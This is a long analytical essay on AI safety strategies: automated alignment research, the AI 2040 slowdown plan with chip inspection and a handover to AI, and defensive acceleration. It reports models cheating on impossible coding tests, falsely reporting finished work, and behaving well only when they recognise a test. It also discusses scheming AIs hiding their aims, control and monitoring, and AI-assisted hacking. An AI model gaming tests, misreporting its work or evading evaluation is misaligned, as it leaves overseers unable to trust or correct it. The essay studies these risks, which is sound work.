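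An example with invented numbers shows why combining results is hard. Suppose people initially think a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and they run ten tests. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a schemer has a 50 percent chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all ten has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being a schemer. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests share a mistaken assumption that lets every schemer pass. The chance that the model is a schemer rises to about 9 percent, and another hundred tests built on the same assumption would barely lower it. Each test report could be accurate, but an assessment that treated the tests as independent would understate the risk by a factor of more than 90.

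Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some AI mistakes are also unlike human ones. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they share the same training. They also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and may lose track of how the results are connected. Eventually, the AI systems' arguments may rely on concepts that humans cannot follow.

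Current models sometimes present bad work as good. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Researchers could catch both because they knew that the tasks were impossible, so these results don't show that people would miss bad work in harder cases.

Scientists have usually recovered from errors of judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon it. In alignment, researchers might correct such an error only after developers had deployed a dangerous system.

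### Remedies and grounds for hope

Since human approval doesn't show that work is correct, Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI systems for these tasks. One is to use similar tasks with checkable answers and rely on the skill carrying over. For instance, a system might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better tests. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the system will have learned to predict the results of bad tests, and nobody can directly check whether the tests it designs are better.

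Alternatively, developers could use scalable oversight to split a hard judgement into easier ones. Experts will still disagree about some of these, and current methods have no good way to combine them when their errors are related, as in the example of the ten tests.

Bowkis and colleagues treat these as open problems and suggest experiments. A red team could have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers, while a blue team looks for them with AI help. Non-experts could work with AI systems on research problems whose answers appeared after the systems' training ended. An AI system could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. Researchers would score the condensed version by how well another system could use it to predict the original conclusions.

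These proposals resemble Carlsmith's, and the two sides agree on much. He accepts that assessing the safety of even the first AI systems that do research is partly conceptual, because someone has to turn varied evidence into a single estimate of risk. He hopes that humans can do this without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues think errors could enter even when humans combine the evidence. Experiments on questions with known answers could narrow this disagreement, but someone would still have to judge whether a method that worked for string theory also works for assessing the safety of a new model.

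Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks people working with AIs would probably converge on wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue only that this could happen and that researchers should work to prevent it. If Soares is right, agreement between researchers and their AI systems would be poor evidence that they had solved the problem.

Carlsmith is hopeful partly because the first AI systems that do alignment research only require people to evaluate work at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating the work of a superintelligence. But he notes that Leike's point about human proposals may not fully apply to AI systems. People usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but they may not have it for an AI system, so they may need to examine its work more closely.

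Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem, because they want AI systems to develop medicines, products and business strategies, which can be hard to judge too. Carlsmith accepts that these incentives have limits. A flawed safety assessment, unlike a bad business plan, might leave no second chance, and the solution might arrive late or come from systems powerful enough to scheme. He thinks that even if full automation fails, automated experiments could produce evidence of danger that persuades people to hold back.

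### How well AI systems choose research

TasteVal is the best measure so far of how well AI systems choose experiments. To separate this skill from programming, Jaffe and Sherburn have the AI system under test describe experiments in words, while a second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. Each run gets up to 40 hours of computation on one advanced chip. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, which 24 human experts attempted under the same conditions, at least two per task. The best human attempt at each task is the standard for comparison.

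The main score is the compute the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it reached the same results with less than half the compute. This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, ignoring the compute used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

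These tasks resemble the easier part of alignment work. One topic is aligning models to resist adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make them misbehave. But every task has a clear score to improve, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant. The experts always had the scoring method, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with experts who also lacked it. Both models usually built their own tests instead, but Opus 4.5's often predicted the true score poorly.

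In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, a weakness that matters more for safety assessments. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. None of 540 official submissions from the models contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions.

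TASTE tests a skill closer to the harder part of alignment work, judging research proposals. Baig and colleagues asked experienced safety researchers to score proposals written by an AI system, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly preferred one to the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for random guessing. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance.

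The researchers' own disagreements are just as relevant. Their estimated agreement was only 53 percent before discussion, and it rose to 68 percent when they had talked and felt confident. The further rise to 77 percent comes partly from keeping only pairs with a large difference in score. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who could all be wrong. Carlsmith's plan depends on good judgement carrying over from checkable problems to uncheckable ones. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators wrote that it is uncertain how well it does.

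### What tools for reading models can support

If people can't judge a piece of research directly, it helps to know whether the system that produced it was trying to mislead them. The simplest way to find out is to read the reasoning that models write down as they work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this written reasoning may become less informative, because more capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

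Interpretability researchers try to understand models from their internal activity. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a case in which this exposed misleading safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being in a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Without that step, a safety assessment could have relied on tests that all shared this flaw.

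Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to write these descriptions and another to reconstruct the activity from them. If the reconstruction is close, the descriptions must have carried much of the information. In checks before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't mention it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

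Lindsey says Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Nanda and colleagues reported a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Interpretability tools can already help researchers investigate bad behaviour after it happens, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them in production. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now they can supplement other evidence that a model's research is honest, but not replace it.

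### The story's three preconditions

For this story to end well, three preconditions must hold:

1. People can tell good AI-produced alignment work from bad.
2. AIs that are still safe to use can do most of the work.
3. The work is finished before more dangerous AIs are built.

More capable AI systems would be able to do more of the alignment research and finish it sooner, but their arguments could be harder to check and they could be more likely to scheme. The story therefore needs a period long enough to finish the research, during which AI systems can do the work and people can still supervise them. *AI 2040* relies on a slowdown to lengthen this period.

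## The case for a coordinated slowdown

AI systems need enough time to do alignment research, and companies racing each other have little to spare. A coordinated slowdown would create that time by agreement. The fullest account of one is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026. In their story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if companies went as fast as they could, but a deal between the United States and China delays it to 2040. Larsen told Axios that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

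### How the deal comes about

Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, but the race continues much as before. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over whether to race through an intelligence explosion ahead of China or to negotiate. The scenario leaves open who wins, but the new president carries out the promised policy in 2029, which in Plan A is a deal.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he may regret opening the story with nothing important happening before the deal. He thinks serious regulation at home would be easier to achieve and would make China more likely to agree. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarised his 80,000 Hours interview, add that he expects slower American progress to slow China too, because Chinese companies build heavily on American work. If so, it would be easier for America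 to regulate at home first, but the story's reason for a deal would be weaker. The president in *AI 2040* turns to China because analysts insist that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone.

### Finding and monitoring the chips

Neither government trusts the other, so each needs a deal that protects it even if the other tries to cheat. The plan relies on controlling chips. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. Under the plan, the two governments tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they do.

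Chips already in use are harder to find, but most are in data centres that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce, which makes them difficult to hide. Sales records help inspectors trace the rest. By one estimate, inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent could supply a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the parties to the agreement. Nobody has attempted a search like this, so the estimate is untested.

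The governments then move the chips into licensed data centres that the other side may inspect, where monitoring equipment shows what the chips are doing. Alexander expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The deal begins with a pause in all training of new models. Training resumes in the early 2030s, once the inspection system is working.

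### A rising limit

From then on, the two governments set a limit on how capable new AIs may be and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training and selling models below the limit. Each country regulates its own companies, and everyone can check that the others are following the rules. Companies must publish how they train their models, but not the trained parameters. Other countries accept the rules in return for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth.

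AI Futures Project wants most progress to come from more compute instead of better algorithms. In replies to readers, it explained that algorithmic advances can leak to covert projects, which would still be short of chips. The plan therefore allows compute to grow, on the understanding that both sides will destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses.

Somebody has to decide when to raise the limit. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's use of compute but includes no procedures for making decisions. If Chinese regulators thought a new model was safe and American regulators did not, seeing the same data centres would not resolve the disagreement.

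Kokotajlo offers a partial answer in the part of his 80,000 Hours interview that Rodriguez and Cox reproduce. He compares the deal to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials distrusted each other but stayed in constant contact to plan the war. In Plan A, hundreds of officials on each side would work together in the same way. But the wartime allies agreed on who the enemy was, while regulators may disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous.

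One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement imagined how the limit could fail without anyone openly breaking the deal. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and rivals copy the method. The American regulator, a young agency with 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, takes months to notice signs that the method may make models more likely to scheme. The president then has to persuade other leaders to give up a popular technique while also dealing with a war in the Middle East. The commenter doubted that regulation like this could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. Regulators with good AI assistants might do better. If they don't, covert projects will benefit too, because better algorithms let them do more with the chips they have.

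### A pause at the level of top experts

In the mid-2030s the limit reaches the level of the best human experts, and the governments stop raising it. The plan stops there on the expectation that AIs at this level could do most alignment research and people could still contain them. Companies keep the AIs in guarded data centres and monitor what they do. When a reader doubted that people would still be in charge after years of living with millions of such AIs, one of the plan's defenders replied that if containment didn't work at this level, the pause would have to come earlier.

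Life changes quickly during the pause because companies can run huge numbers of these AIs, which work faster and more cheaply than people. The economy is already growing by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33, and governments agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz calls the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would still make sense with much slower growth.

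The main purpose of the pause is to solve alignment. People cannot fully trust the first expert-level AIs, so they first use whatever good work those AIs produce to make AIs more trustworthy. The more trustworthy AIs then do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. In the best case Alexander describes, they replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI that researchers can prove to be aligned, or at least willing to accept correction.

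Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours several reasons why a few months would not be enough. A misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so researchers can't count on finding their mistakes quickly. They might have to stop and retrain several times on the way to superintelligence, and safety measures themselves take time. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers without AI help, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough if they had a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. Plan A therefore also needs what automated alignment research needs, including people who can tell good AI research from bad.

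### The handover

By 2040 people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, and governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders keep the "policy layer", so the American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions. But the AIs control the nuclear weapons, and if someone attempts a coup and tries to launch the weapons for no reason, the AIs refuse.

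The argument for this step is that once AIs are reliably aligned, the greatest remaining dangers come from people, who might break the deal, start a war or seize power. Giving AIs the final say over a few critical powers would guard against all of these. But the handover would be very hard to undo if people had misjudged the AIs, so it needs much stronger evidence of alignment than ordinary use does.

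Building superintelligence safely requires even stronger evidence, because a method that works for expert-level AIs may fail for more capable ones. In the story, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the narrative. He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should let them wait.

### Why not go faster?

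Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan addresses five problems, which he listed in order of importance: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, unemployment, and terrorists with biological weapons or similar means. A rapid intelligence explosion would give people little time to deal with any of them.

He argues that most of this danger would remain even if alignment were easy. A company with perfectly obedient superintelligences might be able to take over its own country. China and Russia might expect the company to undermine their governments and could act before it was ready. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved could therefore still support the deal.

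### Why not wait longer?

The authors' main worry about a longer delay is that treaties break down. Alexander points to the START agreements, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals for a few decades. Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years by his count. If a deal on AI collapsed after decades of inaction, the race would resume with little gained from the delay, possibly in the middle of an international crisis.

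Covert projects would also make progress. AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. A reader asked why it would take so long, given that the leading companies were about a year away when the deal began. AI Futures Project replied that the covert project would have very little compute. In one version of the story, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. Legitimate research would therefore have about 200 times as much compute as the covert project.

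This estimate depends on how many algorithmic advances reach the covert project, and team members had different intuitions about that. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the model of covert projects as a current best guess and calls for more work on it. The team also expects inspectors to get better at finding such projects. By 2040 in the story, lie detectors and new monitoring tools have made both governments very confident that no covert project exists.

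Better chips and algorithms would eventually weaken the inspections. An AI that needs a data centre the size of a small city today might one day need only the equipment in a university laboratory. Inspectors could not find every laboratory, so neither government could be sure the other was complying. Alexander thinks governments could slow this trend with little sacrifice but could stop it only through authoritarian measures or by holding back the whole economy.

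He adds a consideration that the paper's main text omits. Advanced AI could help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. He thinks this consideration alone would allow a delay of decades but not of centuries.

These dangers also apply to Plan A if alignment research takes longer than hoped. Rodriguez and Cox note that the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But if the pause ran into the 2050s, it would depend on a treaty more than 20 years old, and covert projects would have had twice as long to catch up.

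### Plans B, C, D and S

*AI 2040* also outlines four other policies that the president could choose:

- **Plan B:** The United States sabotages rival AI projects, above all China's, to gain time.
- **Plan C:** The leading American companies use up their lead over China on safety work.
- **Plan D:** Companies race to superintelligence without slowing down.
- **Plan S:** Governments halt frontier AI development indefinitely.

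In July 2026 Mowshowitz thought the world was still mostly following Plan D. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he had since been encouraged by a petition from 1,000 employees of AI companies. The petition asked that the government be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown with other countries. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

The authors have more sympathy for Plan S than for the other three. One of them told a reader that it "might even be better than Plan A". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), proposes one form such a halt could take. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, but people could continue to use current, safe AI. The halt would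 last until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe.

Nate Soares, from the same institute, prefers Plan S because he doubts that alignment research done with AI help would reach the right answer, which he thinks is probably to stop trying to build superintelligence with anything like current methods. He expects that people who had come so far would continue anyway. He still sees some hope in Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

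A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement suggested how governments could prepare for a halt eventually breaking down. They could destroy many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines inside those factories. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to restore the agreement. Inspectors can also find a factory more easily than they can stop an idea from spreading. The commenter thought China and the United States might use the time to become close partners, as France and Germany have over the past century.

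AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project would matter more in a world where nobody else had advanced AI. The commenter answered that a secretly built AI would have few robots and data centres to take over there, and that the project would struggle to replace chips as they wore out. Who is right depends on how much a superintelligence could achieve with very little equipment, which is hard to test in advance.

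Another reader wanted a long halt to be used to make people more intelligent, for example through genetics, so that wiser generations could decide what to do about AI. AI Futures Project replied that raising intelligence across the population would take at least 40 years. It also doubted that more intelligent people would be less inclined to race, since many people building advanced AI today are very intelligent.

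The authors say people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to last and think more capable AIs would add little to safety research or would be too dangerous. They choose Plan A because they fear even a well-run halt could collapse within about a decade, but Plan A needs its own deal to last at least that long. If either deal broke down in 2037, Plan A would leave the world with expert-level AIs and a few years of their research, while Plan S would leave AI closer to where it was in 2029. The choice therefore depends on whether that research would be worth the extra danger.

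### Which parts do the authors actually want?

Richard Ngo complains that an optimistic forecast hides its authors' wishes, and this applies most clearly to the handover. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, and people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand over to them in 2040. Ngo asks whether this is the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or one they chose because people could easily be persuaded to aim for it.

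He would prefer a much slower handover. He argues that even if experts became confident in the AIs, most people could not understand and consent to such a change within two years. A coordinated handover also seems to require putting international regulators in charge, even though each country's citizens could decide for themselves how much influence AI should have there. One possible reply is that nothing slower or more democratic is feasible, but it is unclear whether the story assumes this.

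Ngo has the same concern about the pace of change during the slowdown, which the authors describe as "five centuries in five years". He doubts that anyone wants this, even people who favour faster progress. He fears that if safety advocates recommend such a future, they will make slower and better outcomes look politically impossible.

Mowshowitz replies in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that he and the authors would also prefer a slower handover. This defends the authors' values but supports Ngo's criticism, since their story shows a faster handover than they want. Larsen's better answer is a supplement that separates the scenario's aspirational parts from its realistic ones. Readers can learn from it what the authors want, but many people will read only the story or a summary.

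Ngo had advised the authors to remove every date after the deal, because the pace would depend on unpredictable things such as research progress and voters' choices. He worried that, with 2040 in the title, many people would hear only that the authors recommend handing power to AIs by then. Mowshowitz thinks critics would have mocked a scenario without dates. The launch report in Axios described a plan to delay superintelligence and didn't mention a handover, so it didn't give the impression Ngo feared.

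The public may find the handover harder to accept than the delay. An AI that can refuse a president's order to launch nuclear weapons has a power that no elected official could overrule. It does more than carry out assigned tasks, even though it does not set policy. A government might need far longer than two years to win consent for giving an AI that power.

### What the slowdown depends on

When the deal begins, superintelligence is only about a year away, so governments have little time to act on a warning. After that, inspection and restraint have to last for more than a decade. The story has three preconditions:

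1. The danger is recognised while there is time to act.
2. The leading states can verify limits and want to keep them.
3. Covert projects stay far behind.

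## The case for building defences first

A slowdown protects people only while governments keep to it. Advocates of defensive acceleration want people to be safer even if some governments, companies or AIs misbehave. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed the idea in a 2023 essay and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to build better defences without handing more power to central authorities.

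He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists sequence a new virus, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility follow within weeks. Most people do nothing special, because their buildings already filter the air. About 60 percent put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends within two months, and nobody has to close the city or find out who made the virus.

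### Why easier defence spreads power

Buterin's argument is political as well as technical. Communities that are easy to defend, like those in mountainous Switzerland, can govern themselves without a powerful protector. When attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules, or they accept a protector who then stays in charge. Better defences would therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe and also the risk that one person or group uses AI to seize power.

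Buterin supports this by asking what happens if people drop one part of the idea. If they spread technology widely without favouring defence, anyone might cause a disaster. If they favour defence but centralise it, they have no protection when the central authority makes a mistake. His example is the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid-19 is airborne. If they try to hold technology back, they give up enormous benefits and reward whoever cheats. Buterin thinks restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons, but not forever.

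### Why the balance differs by field

The balance between offence and defence is roughly how much an attacker must spend to do harm, compared with what defenders must spend to prevent it. In computing, defenders have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. But a developer who fixes a flaw can send the fix to every user at almost no cost. Defence is harder in biology, because human bodies can't be updated remotely like software. A virus copies itself, but people have to manufacture and deliver every filter and vaccine dose.

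Information raises a different problem because people disagree about who is attacking. Almost everyone would call someone who empties a stranger's bank account a thief, but they won't agree on which political messages are manipulative.

The balance can also change over time. A program that finds software flaws helps attackers as long as people run old code that nobody has checked. Once developers use the same program before every release, it mostly helps defenders.

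### What if both sides have advanced AI?

Buterin applied these ideas to the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the worse of the scenario's two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. It releases biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

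This objection about consistency is a good one as long as the second-strongest AI is still working for people. Buterin names three conditions for that kind of defence to succeed. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

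Defences would not have to be perfect. Buterin thinks an AI that already held a strong position would be deterred by a high chance of its attack failing even partly. This deterrent is weaker against an AI that can wait, which could keep gathering strength until it was almost certain to win.

If he is right, it is dangerous to try to get one well-meaning country or company far ahead of everyone else, because if its AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody could resist it. He therefore wants capable AI to spread, including through open weights, though he doesn't favour speeding up the most advanced systems just because they are open. However, wide access could make it harder to give defenders a head start.

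### Biology

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold. In a population without immunity, one measles case typically infects 12 to 18 others, so this would be just enough to stop even measles.

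The combined reduction depends heavily on coverage. On a rough calculation, if each measure reached only half of the situations in which a disease spreads, the three factors would fall to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, and the combined reduction to about 2.9-fold. Measles would still spread fast, while cases of the original strain of Covid-19, which caused about three new infections per case, would hold roughly steady.

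Buterin's plan for detecting a weapon that spreads silently relies on devices that continuously sequence genetic material from the environment. Sequencing could reveal a new virus, while standard PCR tests can find only known ones. He concedes that his biological measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. He also thinks a full biological war waged by an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did.

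Plan A holds that attackers have the advantage in biology. The usual argument is that an attacker needs one pathogen to work once, while defenders have to protect billions of people, most of whom won't pay for protection in advance. AI may also speed up pathogen design, which happens partly on computers, more than it speeds up vaccine trials, factories and building work. This view fits Plan A's rule that companies keep their trained parameters secret, since nobody could recall every copy of a released model that helped terrorists make a virus.

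Current defence programmes could weaken the attacker's advantage at several points. Some companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, which makes an attack harder for anyone without a laboratory that can make DNA. Wastewater monitoring gives earlier warning. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a 2021 cryptocurrency windfall, has funded work on open-source vaccines and cheap rapid tests. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps work even against a pathogen that nobody has identified, without anyone having to make a decision in a crisis.

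However, somebody has to pay for these defences in advance. A landlord who installs good air filters bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people the tenants would otherwise have infected. A story in which landlords install them anyway needs a reason for them to do so. Buterin proposes new ways of funding such public goods. He also suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give laboratories and data centres a reason to pay for security.

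### Computer security in 2026

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He expects that developers' own AI tools will eventually find every serious flaw before release, or prove mathematically that critical software does what it should. He cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of the best code, though he took the trend from an AI-generated survey. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent AIs could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. This is a reasonable argument about how secure computers might eventually become, but the events of 2026 are better evidence about the period before then.

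In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and maintainers of important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. By the autumn, developers were fixing flaws rapidly. In October they patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). At the start of November, experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks.

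But three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, an old kind of weakness that lets an outsider insert commands into a database.

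These attackers didn't need the best AI. Many used cheap open models with safeguards that are easy to overcome, combined with software that security teams had built to test their own defences. So a tool made for defence can also help attackers, which makes it harder for funders to decide what to accelerate.

The NCSC also gave grounds for hope. None of the weaknesses was new, and the agency judged that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the brush that made it so dangerous.

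Even when defenders find a flaw first, organisations still have to install the fix. Attackers can often work out what the flaw was by comparing the software before and after the update, so publishing a fix also helps them build an attack. Suppose an organisation takes 40 days to install a fix, and attackers need 30 days to turn it into a working attack. The organisation is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 39 days.

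Installing fixes faster shortens the time that systems are vulnerable but leaves less time for testing. A string of technology failures in November 2026 drew attention to this risk. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said it had no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The article notes that rushing to patch flaws found by AI can cause glitches, but it offers this as a general explanation and doesn't show how many of the November outages began that way.

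The fear of causing an outage also limits how far defenders can use AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works. Defence often has no such signal, and a defender's AI acts on live systems, where one bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats, and says that autonomous AI systems are not yet ready to be relied on for defence.

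Even perfect software would not stop every attack. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

Defenders also have less time to act. On 1 December the NCSC described a "significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency now wants organisations to patch within hours and expose less of their equipment to the internet. Some security companies are already turning away clients because they can't keep up with the rise in attacks, according to Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026). Others in the industry disagree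 about how stretched it is.

So far, this evidence supports Buterin's claim that defence can work, since the attacks exploited weaknesses that people knew how to fix. It also shows that a head start for defenders is worth little if organisations cannot use it, because attackers still got in with much weaker models than the one defenders had early access to.

### Persuasion

An AI might not need weapons or hacking if it could persuade people that they had nothing to fear. Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interest. This AI could be slightly weaker than the persuader, because it and the person would be resisting the persuader together. He cites a Taiwanese app that runs on the user's phone and checks messages for scams and rumours. Equipping everyone would take a long time, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and key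 programmers.

A slightly weaker AI adviser may be able to spot a false web address, but it is less clear that it could expose a misleading argument by a much more capable AI. People face the same difficulty when they use AI to judge alignment research. The adviser also has to be trustworthy, so this defence depends on some progress in alignment.

### If there isn't enough time

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argue that building defences would be a fine plan if strong AI were 50 years away, but that it may be only a few years away, so governments also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin largely agrees, and thinks superintelligence would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less risky still in 30.

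His first choice is legal liability. If that isn't enough, he wants the world to be able to cut available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would have to cover all the chips, so no government could exempt its own military. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

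The same rule would switch off most of the chips that defenders use to run their own AI, just when they were trying to catch up. States would also have to agree to put the mechanism in their chips, so this version of the story depends on some of the same conditions as a coordinated slowdown. But Buterin expects that the secure hardware that defenders need will also help check compliance with a treaty. He regards all such measures as temporary, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

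### Gradual and abrupt progress

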